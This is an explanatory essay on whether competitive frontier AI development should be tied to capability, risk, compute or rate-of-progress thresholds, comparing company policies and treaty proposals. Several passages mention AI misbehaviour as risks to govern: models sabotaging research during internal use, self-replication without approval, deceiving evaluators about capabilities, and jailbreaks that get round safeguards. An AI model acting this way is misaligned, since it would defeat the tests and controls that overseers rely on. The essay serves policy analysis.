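# Should competitive AI development be tied to explicit capability or risk thresholds?

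## What thresholds are and how competing developers use them

In AI governance, a threshold is a limit that a company or government sets in advance. Once an AI model passes it, the developer must add safeguards or stop. The limit may concern what the model can do, how much harm it could cause, how much computation went into it, or how fast models are improving. AI companies began writing such limits into their own policies in 2023. Those policies later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It is less clear whether the limits can hold, because the companies that would have to stop are racing one another.

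### The companies and the race

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. In late 2026, the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Elon Musk's SpaceX and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also build large models.

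Much of the competition between developers is ordinary commercial rivalry, which Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes as "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". Developers need the cash because computing power is so expensive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which analyzes the prospectus Anthropic published before it sold shares to the public, puts the company's commitments to pay for computing at roughly $800 billion. A company with bills that large cannot let its product stay second-best for long. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz links partly to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals' models.

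Developers have even more to lose by falling behind when they use AI to build AI. If better models speed up the work on their successors, a developer that falls behind may keep falling further behind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's researchers credited much of the gain to help from AI itself. In the full form of this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this.

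A company that slows down alone risks losing customers, and then the revenue it needs to buy chips, while its rivals release their models anyway. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the best-known statement of this worry, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet. It also profits from continuing, which is a reason to check the argument closely but does not refute it.

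Competition can also push developers toward responsible practices, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies grew more interested in the practice once they heard it was why they had lost the candidate. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he grants that a commercial race to the bottom is very real.

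### Kinds of threshold

Most company policies are based on capability thresholds. With a capability threshold, a developer commits to adding safeguards or stopping once a model can do a specific thing. For example, a developer might promise to block weapons-related requests once a model can help a science graduate make a biological weapon.

A risk threshold sets a limit on the harm itself, based on its probability and size. A regulator might forbid any model that adds more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a thousand deaths. Some proposals specify only the size. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential Anthropic proposal for Congress, which would block models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A full risk threshold would also specify how probable the harm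 must be.

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation at which a developer's duties begin, used as a proxy for capability. For instance, a law could require any developer planning a training run above a stated number of arithmetic operations to notify the government.

A rate-of-progress threshold concerns how fast models improve rather than what any single model can do. Anthropic's version applies when the company observes or expects progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI. In Anthropic's example, computation grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, and because the gains multiply, the result would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The threshold also requires that automated research plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling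 and that further acceleration look likely.

Finally, a red line forbids a capability or use regardless of the developer's safeguards. For example, a treaty might ban any AI system that can copy itself to other computers without human approval, even if its owner guards it well.

These kinds of limit serve different purposes. People ultimately care about harm, but nobody can yet estimate its probability reliably. Testers can observe capabilities more directly, and computation is easier still to measure. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts on 98 statements about thresholds. The experts generally agreed that governance needs several types of threshold, each with its own purpose. They also widely agreed that compute thresholds should not be the only basis for deciding whether a risk is unacceptable, and some warned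 that developers could game them. The survey had no direct question about whether thresholds are an appropriate tool, so it is weak evidence that experts want them at all.

### Safeguards or a stop, and at which stage

A developer whose model crosses a threshold does not always have to stop. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes two thresholds that are usually applied in sequence. A model reaches an "enabling capability threshold" when it has an ability that could lead to extreme harm without added protections, and the developer then assesses the model more closely and strengthens its safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" then determines whether the developer may train the model further or deploy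 it with those safeguards in place. The developer has to stop only if the model fails this second test.

A stop can also apply to training (the computation that produces the model), to internal deployment (the developer's own use of the model, often before outsiders see it), or finally to public release. The right stage depends on the danger. A model that could help strangers build weapons does little harm inside the company unless someone steals it, but a model that might sabotage research becomes dangerous as soon as the company's own engineers rely on it.

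Anthropic has described that second danger to investors. According to its prospectus, as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, and misbehaviour in internal use could introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. A rule that applied only at release would come too late to prevent this. Under its current policy, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this sort than the models it has already analysed, but it may keep using the model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but a pause in release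 does not by itself end training or internal use.

### An if-then commitment, step by step

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a model reaches a stated threshold. Its main attraction is that it helps developers time their safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum argues that the structure keeps developers from adding safeguards too early or too late. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons shows how the steps fit together.

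The developer first describes the dangerous ability. This takes threat modelling, which means working out how a model could lead to a catastrophe and who would need its help with which tasks. Anthropic's threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them, with potentially catastrophic damage. Its separate threshold for novel weapons concerns well-funded teams that lack one of the world's few leading specialists.

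The developer then tests for the ability, and it should act while the model still seems some way short of the threshold. It needs this safety margin because testers may miss skills that a determined attacker would draw out, and a model may improve between rounds of tests. Anthropic's first policy used a sixfold buffer. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to support a precise number, and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. Another kind of margin is to add safeguards as a precaution. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies did this when they released models in 2025, because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons.

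If the model reaches the threshold or comes too close, the developer applies the safeguards. For this threshold, Anthropic lists classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, and access controls that exempt trusted users such as vetted scientists. It also has people attack the system to look for jailbreaks (prompts that get round the protections). Finally, it guards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could use them to run the model without the classifiers.

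The developer next judges the remaining risk. In Anthropic's formulation, it should be able to argue strongly that neither its products nor the theft of its model weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. No number defines "significantly", so the judgment depends heavily on who makes it.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. The company must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.4 has no automatic pause for this threshold. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard but does not guarantee it, and says it would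 "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Developers need a baseline to judge the remaining risk, and they can choose between two. Absolute risk is the whole risk a model poses, whatever other developers do. Marginal risk is what the model adds to existing risk, including the risk from rivals' models. Suppose a model would give real help to a hundred would-be attackers in a year, and ninety-five of them could get the same help from a competitor. Its absolute risk reflects all hundred attackers, while its marginal risk reflects only the five who could not.

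If a rival releases an equivalent model without safeguards, a developer that looks at absolute risk keeps its own safeguards, while one that looks at marginal risk may conclude that its safeguards no longer prevent much harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a fixed standard could handicap a company whose rivals take less care, while marginal comparisons invite "risk creep", in which each developer adds too little risk to cross its own threshold but the total keeps rising.

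In mid-2025 the Forum's members used different baselines for measuring risk. Meta counted only "net new" outcomes, meaning harms that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not already make possible. Microsoft and Amazon also compared their models with what was already available. Anthropic compared a model's dangers, before safeguards, with a fixed 2023 baseline, but reserved the right to reconsider its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. Anthropic's current policy requires it to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its own marginal contribution is small. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

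### From the first policy to the calls for pacing

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the company's original promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI followed later that year, in 2023, with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Schuett and colleagues recount that 28 governments also signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, at the first AI Safety Summit, calling for collective management of the risks of advanced AI.

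In May 2024, leading AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds. More than a dozen companies went on to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on thresholds, tests and safeguards for severe risks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

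In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to meet the strictest standards regardless of what its rivals did. It has amended the policy several times since, and in early December it still listed version 3.4, in force since July, as current.

By then the debate had moved towards the speed of development. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for pacing, or slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Karpf notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 10 November that it had met its own rate-of-progress threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

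People who accept these definitions still disagree about how to use them. Some want common thresholds that bind every developer, so that no company falls behind by stopping. Others think a company's strictest obligations should depend on what its rivals do, since one company pausing alone might leave the world less safe. Advocates of pacing would slow development to give safety research time to catch up. A more cautious group would stop building more capable models now, before anyone reaches a threshold, because they do not trust developers to recognise the dangerous level in time. Critics of thresholds would not tie development to them at all, because they doubt that a line drawn in advance can match the real danger.

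## The case for common thresholds that bind every developer

Supporters of common thresholds worry that developers in a race watch the wrong distance. They track how far they are from their rivals, when they should also track how far they are from a capability that would make their models much more dangerous. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. At some levels of capability, a small further gain brings a disproportionate rise in harm.
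2. Competing developers set their speed by their position relative to rivals, not by their distance from such a level.
3. Each developer bears only part of the harm it risks.
4. So a race will carry developers past dangerous levels unless a shared rule ties their progress to those levels.

Premise 1 depends on danger rising suddenly, because a gradual rise would leave no level that deserves special treatment. Premises 2 and 3 depend on whether competitors stop at limits they know about. If they do, a clear warning could replace the rule. The conclusion also raises practical questions, because a rule may be necessary but unworkable. To make it work, people must be able to define the dangerous level precisely, detect in time that a model has reached it, and make companies and states comply.

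### Why a race might overshoot

The disproportionate rise in premise 1, or threshold effect, could come from tasks with several necessary steps. For example, a novice attempting a three-step attack might have a 90% chance of success at each of two steps but only a 1% chance at the third, so the whole attack would succeed less than 1% of the time. A model that made the two easy steps certain would raise the overall chance only to 1%, while a model that raised the hard step to 50% would raise it to about 40%.

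*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes biological attacks in roughly this way, with models already helping a great deal with planning while the physical steps remain hard. It adds that attackers may have several routes through a hard step, so the bottleneck protects people less than the multiplication suggests. If models improve at the hard step slowly, the danger in the example also rises slowly.

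AI research could produce a different threshold effect. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that AI systems that improve their successors could start a self-reinforcing cycle and soon lead to AI far more capable than people. They also report skeptics' reply that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

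Rendall and colleagues offer evidence about states for premise 2. A US congressional commission recommended in 2024 that the government fund a program like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches the most competent people at most cognitive tasks. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Someone who believes this will care far more about being first than about any particular level of capability. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States could provoke the race it fears.

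Companies face a similar incentive. Suppose a developer leads its closest rival by two months. If it stops for two months, it loses that lead whether a dangerous capability is weeks or years away. But premise 2 is too strong if taken literally, because developers do test for dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. The argument needs only the weaker claim that developers usually put competition ahead of caution when the two conflict.

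Premise 3 concerns who bears the losses from a disaster. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion expects to earn $10 billion from a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $20 trillion pandemic. The expected harm is $20 billion, twice the profit. But the company can lose at most its $1 trillion value, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion and it still expects to come out ahead by releasing the model.

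Governments could narrow this gap by making companies liable for the damage, but no company can pay more than it owns. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy blog, adds that neither liability nor criminal penalties can deter behavior that ends in an irreversible loss of human control. A developer would suffer from that catastrophe too, but it would bear only its own share of the harm, and it might not prevent the catastrophe by stopping while others continued.

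Leading companies accept part of this reasoning and admit that one company's restraint is not enough. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic describes safety as "a collective action problem", and that Google DeepMind expects its own framework to protect society only if other developers offer similar protection.

### What a threshold adds to general caution

An explicit threshold is better than a general promise to be careful, partly because the developer sets it before the model is finished. A company with a finished model has already spent the money, its customers are waiting and a rival may be weeks behind, so it will be tempted to read an ambiguous test result as reassuring. Companies can also agree on a limit more easily years earlier, when none of them knows which companies it will hurt.

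The OECD.AI post compares this with nuclear power, where operators must prove that the chance of failure is extremely low before they start a plant, even if they do not yet know how to build one that safe. The required level of safety then depends on what people need rather than on what developers can manage. A company can withdraw an early promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, so supporters of common thresholds want a rule that no single developer can rewrite.

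A threshold also gives rivals something specific to agree on. When two companies promise caution, neither can tell whether the other has kept its word, because they may define caution differently. If both promise not to release a model that can copy itself to other computers, each knows what to expect from the other and has less to fear from holding such a model back.

Outsiders can check a threshold only if it is precise. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) call for thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same access would reach the same verdict. Some dangers are easier to define this precisely than others. The OECD.AI post notes that self-replication involves identifiable actions, while "power-seeking" might cover anything from acquiring more computing power to answering a question persuasively.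 The post recommends marking the clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases, then working through others to shrink the grey area between them.

A threshold lets developers move as fast as they like below it, whereas general caution would slow harmless models along with dangerous ones. This works only if the threshold is not too low. Raman and colleagues argue that a threshold should not treat every detectable gain in a dangerous ability as intolerable, because that would discourage honest testing. The developer with the most sensitive tests would have to stop first.

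### Red lines by international agreement

The most ambitious proposal is a treaty. In September 2025 two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported more than 200 signatories at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list has since passed 300 and includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Signatures like his show that some people at competing AI companies want a limit on the race, though the signatures do not bind those companies.

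The campaign leaves the exact lines to scientists and diplomats, but it gives examples. Some concern uses, such as letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons. A ban like that has little to do with races past a dangerous level, because it applies equally to weak and strong models. The argument about races applies directly to other examples, which concern what systems can do. One would forbid systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization", but this wording leaves it unclear whether a developer could comply simply by authorizing the improvement.

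Under the campaign's proposed treaty, governments would agree on a list of prohibitions and a way to verify compliance, and would appoint an independent body to oversee both. National regulators would license advanced systems, require audits and punish violations. Because the same rules would apply everywhere, a company could not escape them by moving to another country.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines describes red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. It treats this as a strength, since even hostile governments want to avoid disasters that cross borders. One precedent it cites is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose verification body has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. Unlike a chemical stockpile, which inspectors can weigh, AI is not easy to count, as Rendall and colleagues observe, and experts often misjudge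 what it can do.

Red lines may also be stricter than "lowest common denominator" suggests. The OECD.AI post proposes that regulators require developers to show in advance, and with high confidence, that their systems will not cross a line even when a user tries to trick them. It concludes that developers of many current language models probably cannot show this, and that a developer who fails should redesign the system. Strictly applied, this rule could keep today's leading models off the market. Governments counting on those models for economic growth may well refuse to sign it.

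Governments have moved toward common thresholds but have not adopted any. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body to set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Convening states is much weaker than requiring developers to stop, but it would at least give governments a set moment to act. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

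Britain, France and Japan signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November, along with six other governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and the developers among them promised to maintain ways of shutting models down, even during training. The declaration sets no capability threshold that would require a shutdown. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. Two weeks later, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), the head of the United Nations asked countries to establish safeguards within a year, a timetable that runs past the campaign's deadline.

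### Setting the limit short of the danger

A treaty could identify the right dangers but set the limits in the wrong place. In February 2025, after companies and governments had promised in Seoul to define intolerable risks, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, examined where to set those limits. They recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. They want limits in place before harm occurs, rather than a response afterward, because the harms could be devastating and good data are scarce.

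In practice this means setting thresholds early. Raman and colleagues would act at a "substantial" increase in risk instead of a "severe" one. If the red line is a model that can replicate itself, they want the threshold several levels before that. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, they suggest a limit about halfway to the ability of a human expert, because the developer cannot recall the model after release. They would also set some thresholds without giving credit for safeguards, because attackers can easily get around them. Such thresholds are stricter than the usual if-then commitment, which lets a developer continue once its safeguards are good enough.

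Like the Frontier Model Forum, the Berkeley recommendations warn that risk can rise gradually when developers compare a new model only with rivals' models. If each model is 10% more useful to attackers than the last, models become about 2.6 times as useful to them after ten releases, even though no single release looks alarming. For weapons, Raman and colleagues prefer to compare a model with sources that do not depend on AI, such as the scientific literature and technical manuals.

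Raman and colleagues propose thresholds in eight categories, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption. The deception threshold is one of the most useful. A model would cross it by substantially and persistently deceiving its evaluators about its capabilities or safety, which would make every other test unreliable. The argument about competitive races applies less well to the social categories. Discrimination and job losses build up over time and depend heavily on how people use a model, so there may be no level at which the harm jumps. For harms that accumulate, Raman and colleagues suggest restricting some uses or requiring more safety work, without necessarily halting development.

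Supporters of common thresholds do not want companies to set the limits alone. Tolerance for risk varies between institutions and countries, and a rich country could withstand infrastructure damage that might be catastrophic for a poor one. Regulators would therefore decide how much risk is acceptable, and developers would have to prove that their models stay within that limit. In a survey that Raman and colleagues cite, between 51% and 78% of experts wanted third parties to set such thresholds.

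The drawback of setting thresholds early is easier to see now than in 2025. One of the Berkeley thresholds covers any model that substantially accelerates AI research and development, and METR's finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress suggests that models have already crossed it. If so, developers would now have to give regulators proof of safety, but experts have not agreed on what such proof should look like. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found no consensus on the best way to model AI risks, and three of them had helped write the Berkeley recommendations. Regulators who act on rough thresholds will sometimes stop a harmless model. Raman and colleagues accept that risk because they think allowing a dangerous model would be far worse.

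### One floor and one way to measure it

Anterola and colleagues start from the thresholds that companies already have. Their July 2026 proposal grew out of an idea from Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a lead organizer of the red lines campaign. They want common minimum thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, and a shared procedure for measuring whether a model has reached them.

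Outsiders cannot easily compare one company's limits with another's. For biological weapons, Anthropic's threshold covers models that "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. OpenAI's covers models that give novices "meaningful" assistance compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's covers models whose help adds expected harm "at severe scale". The companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders cannot tell which company would act first.

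This secrecy can push standards down. A company that adopts a weaker trigger can release its models sooner and still claim to honor much the same commitments as everyone else. A stricter rival loses sales and gets no credit for its caution, because customers and regulators cannot see the difference. That gives the rival, and then other companies, a reason to weaken their own triggers.

Company policies can differ widely, as they did for two models from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI judged that the model had reached its "High" threshold for cyberattacks and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold, so its policy did not require any response. Anthropic restricted access to the model voluntarily. The floor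 that Anterola and colleagues propose would apply to any model that completes the whole attack even once within a fixed computing budget, so both companies would have had to strengthen their safeguards.

A common floor rules out only weaker triggers, so a company can still be stricter by using the shared test and setting its own trigger lower. It could promise to act when a model completes half of the simulated attack, for example, and outsiders could confirm both that the promise is stricter than the floor and that the company has kept it.

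The proposal is less complete than this example suggests. Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected harm from cyberattacks, but they find the evidence on biological weapons too limited to set a floor. They also acknowledge that the floor would at first serve only for comparison and auditing. It would bind companies once an organization had the power to audit them and impose consequences.

### Would everyone settle at the floor?

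Critics can object that a minimum tends to become the normal standard. Exceeding the minimum still causes delays and loses a company customers, and a company that does only what is required now has a better excuse, because it can say that it meets the agreed standard.

The floor for automated AI research gives this objection some force, because Anterola and colleagues deliberately base it on the least demanding company threshold. A model would cross it by speeding up AI progress to at least five times the earlier trend for at least three months. Anthropic's own threshold requires only a doubling, which Anterola and colleagues assume must last a year. Either way the developer gains an extra year of progress, because twelve months at double speed yield 24 months' worth and three months at five times the speed yield 15. But AI has to be more capable to sustain the faster pace, so the common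 floor would take effect later. By Anterola and colleagues' measure, Anthropic was progressing at about 2.7 times the earlier trend when it announced Mythos Preview in April. In November it disclosed that it had met its own threshold.

Anterola and colleagues reply that the floor is set low so that every company should be willing to accept it, and that any company can do more. They also think standards are already under pressure to fall, and that a common floor would reduce that pressure. Anthropic's retreat in February 2026 supports this view, since the company weakened its promises when there was no common floor. For cyberattacks, the proposed floor would have raised Anthropic's formal standard. A shared measurement could even benefit stricter companies by letting them prove to customers and recruits that their standards are higher.

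This is a good answer to the worry that a floor would make companies less careful, but it does not show that the floor is high enough to prevent the overshoot that supporters of common thresholds fear. Under the proposed rule for AI research, a developer could advance at four times the earlier trend indefinitely and never cross the threshold. If a dangerous capability could be reached at that pace, every company could race past it while obeying the rule. Raman and colleagues would place the limit well short of the danger, even if companies objected. Anterola and colleagues place it where companies have already implicitly agreed to act, which makes it easier to adopt but ties it less closely to the danger.

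## The case for thresholds that depend on what rivals do

Until governments adopt common thresholds, each developer has to decide what it will do if its model becomes dangerous while its rivals keep developing theirs. One answer is to publish its thresholds and add the safeguards it can manage on its own, but promise to stop only if its rivals are careful too. Anthropic has held roughly this position since February 2026. It argues that society faces the combined risk from every developer's models, so a careful developer that stops alone may leave the world less safe.

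Suppose two companies offer models that could help someone build a biological weapon, and each receives 500 dangerous requests a year. The careful company blocks 95% of them and the careless one blocks half, so 275 get through in total. If the careful company withdraws its model and its users switch to the rival, the rival receives all 1,000 requests and 500 get through.

This result depends on the rival having an equally capable model. If the rival's model is weaker, attackers lose the best help available when the careful company withdraws. The argument is also weaker for dangers that arise inside a company, such as a model that sabotages research. That danger does not move to a rival when users switch, so a company that stops removes its own share of it. To justify continuing, the company has to claim that its safety research and its influence on other developers reduce risk more than its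 models increase it.

### From a promise to pause to version 3.0

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter levels for more capable models. According to GovAI, the company promised to pause if a model reached a new level before that level's safeguards were ready. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, but it could not yet tell what safeguards more advanced models would need, so for ASL-4 and above, its promise to pause depended on standards it had largely not written.

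Anthropic hoped the promise would push its own staff to build safeguards and encourage rivals to adopt similar policies. It also expected each threshold crossing to produce evidence that would persuade other companies and governments to act. It knew some later safeguards, such as protection against attacks by states, might be beyond any single company, and hoped governments would be helping by the time it needed them.

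Anthropic's policy always had an exception for what other developers did, and it widened over time. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if any other frontier developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

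Other revisions, listed in the change history of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaced fixed rules with the company's judgment. The original policy required stronger safeguards once a model could replicate itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024 the company made this ability a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand, and it first activated ASL-3 that same month.

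Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some are persuasive. For example, it excluded insiders because the weapons threat at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a jailbreak was more likely to allow that than a theft by one of a few employees. But a company that can revise its standard when the time comes to meet it will find such reasons more easily than an outsider would.

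Version 3.0 made the largest change. Anthropic explained that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models were available by the time the trial ended. With evidence this unclear, other companies and governments had little reason to act.

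Anthropic had also expected more from governments, which had turned their attention to competitiveness and economic growth. It had come to doubt that it could meet the highest standards alone. It cited the research institute RAND, which had described security against the top-priority operations of the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would easily comply, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy and removed the promise instead.

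Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ widely for models that automate AI research. For these models, Anthropic recommends that the industry have security that even state-backed attackers are unlikely to defeat, and internal controls that would stop even a chief executive from misusing a model. Its own plan includes doing ambitious security research, keeping central records of all critical development work, using AI to search those records for signs of trouble, and publishing progress reports. Research into strong security is valuable, but a company could carry out this whole plan and still lack the security Anthropic recommends.

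Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals on which it grades itself. By April 2026, it had met its goal of launching security research projects and had replaced that goal with more detailed ones. The roadmap may keep staff working on safety, as the original policy did, but if Anthropic misses a goal, it only has to report the failure.

Anthropic made four smaller revisions between April and July, ending with the current version 3.4, but none restored the promise to pause. One clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. Another let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports.

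### When Anthropic would still have to delay

An appendix to the policy lists the cases in which Anthropic's duties depend on its competitors. The appendix contains two commitments to delay, both about "highly capable" models, the policy's term for models that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. With a six-month lead, for example, it would have to wait if its safeguards needed four more months, but if they needed a year, it could go ahead without them as soon as its rivals drew close.

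The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does. Under a further clause, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

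Anthropic's policy requires it to hold back when it is far ahead, because it then loses little by waiting, and when everyone else is careful, because nobody can then take advantage of its caution. In a close race with even one careless developer, the company promises only to "strongly consider" a pause, even though it gave this situation as its reason for changing the policy.

Anthropic is also less likely to have to delay when it knows little about its competitors. Both duties to delay begin only when it has clear or strong evidence about them, and it expects to often lack enough information to judge. If a rival had excellent safeguards but kept them secret, Anthropic would not have to match them.

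Supporters can reply that this gives rivals a reason to show what they are doing. Suppose the two leading developers adopted the same terms. Each would know that if it demonstrated strong safeguards, the other would have to match them, so it could be careful without fear that the other would undercut it. But if each waited for the other to go first, neither would have any duty to delay. Terms like these can keep a high standard in place once developers have reached it, but they do much less to help developers reach it.

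The appendix first became relevant in November, when Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated research. Zinner reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models, did not say which ones, and was still "evaluating the implications". The duty that comes with a lead can apply to a model Anthropic is about to develop. But the company would also need clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, which is hard to imagine because its models compared poorly with rivals' as recently as the third quarter.

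Anthropic then slowed down anyway. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, it delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its security. So a developer can act cautiously without having promised to. But nobody outside the company could have counted on the delay, and a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what Anthropic will do next time.

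### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer produced a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It also had to judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

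The two companies therefore have opposite defaults. OpenAI started with a duty to have safeguards, which it could relax if it had proof that a rival was careless. Anthropic starts with no duty to delay its most capable models, but takes one on if there is proof that its rivals are careful or far behind. When neither company knows much about its rivals, OpenAI's default is more cautious.

Developers write clauses like OpenAI's because they fear that the least careful company will set the pace, but the clauses can let them lower their own safeguards almost to that company's level. If the least careful developer blocks half of all dangerous requests, another company could lower its own rate from 95% to 55% and still have the stronger safeguards. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition.

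Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in 2025. It described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said its adoption of its own framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Rivals and regulators would find this harder to rely on than OpenAI's clause, because it is unclear how many organizations would have to follow, or how closely.

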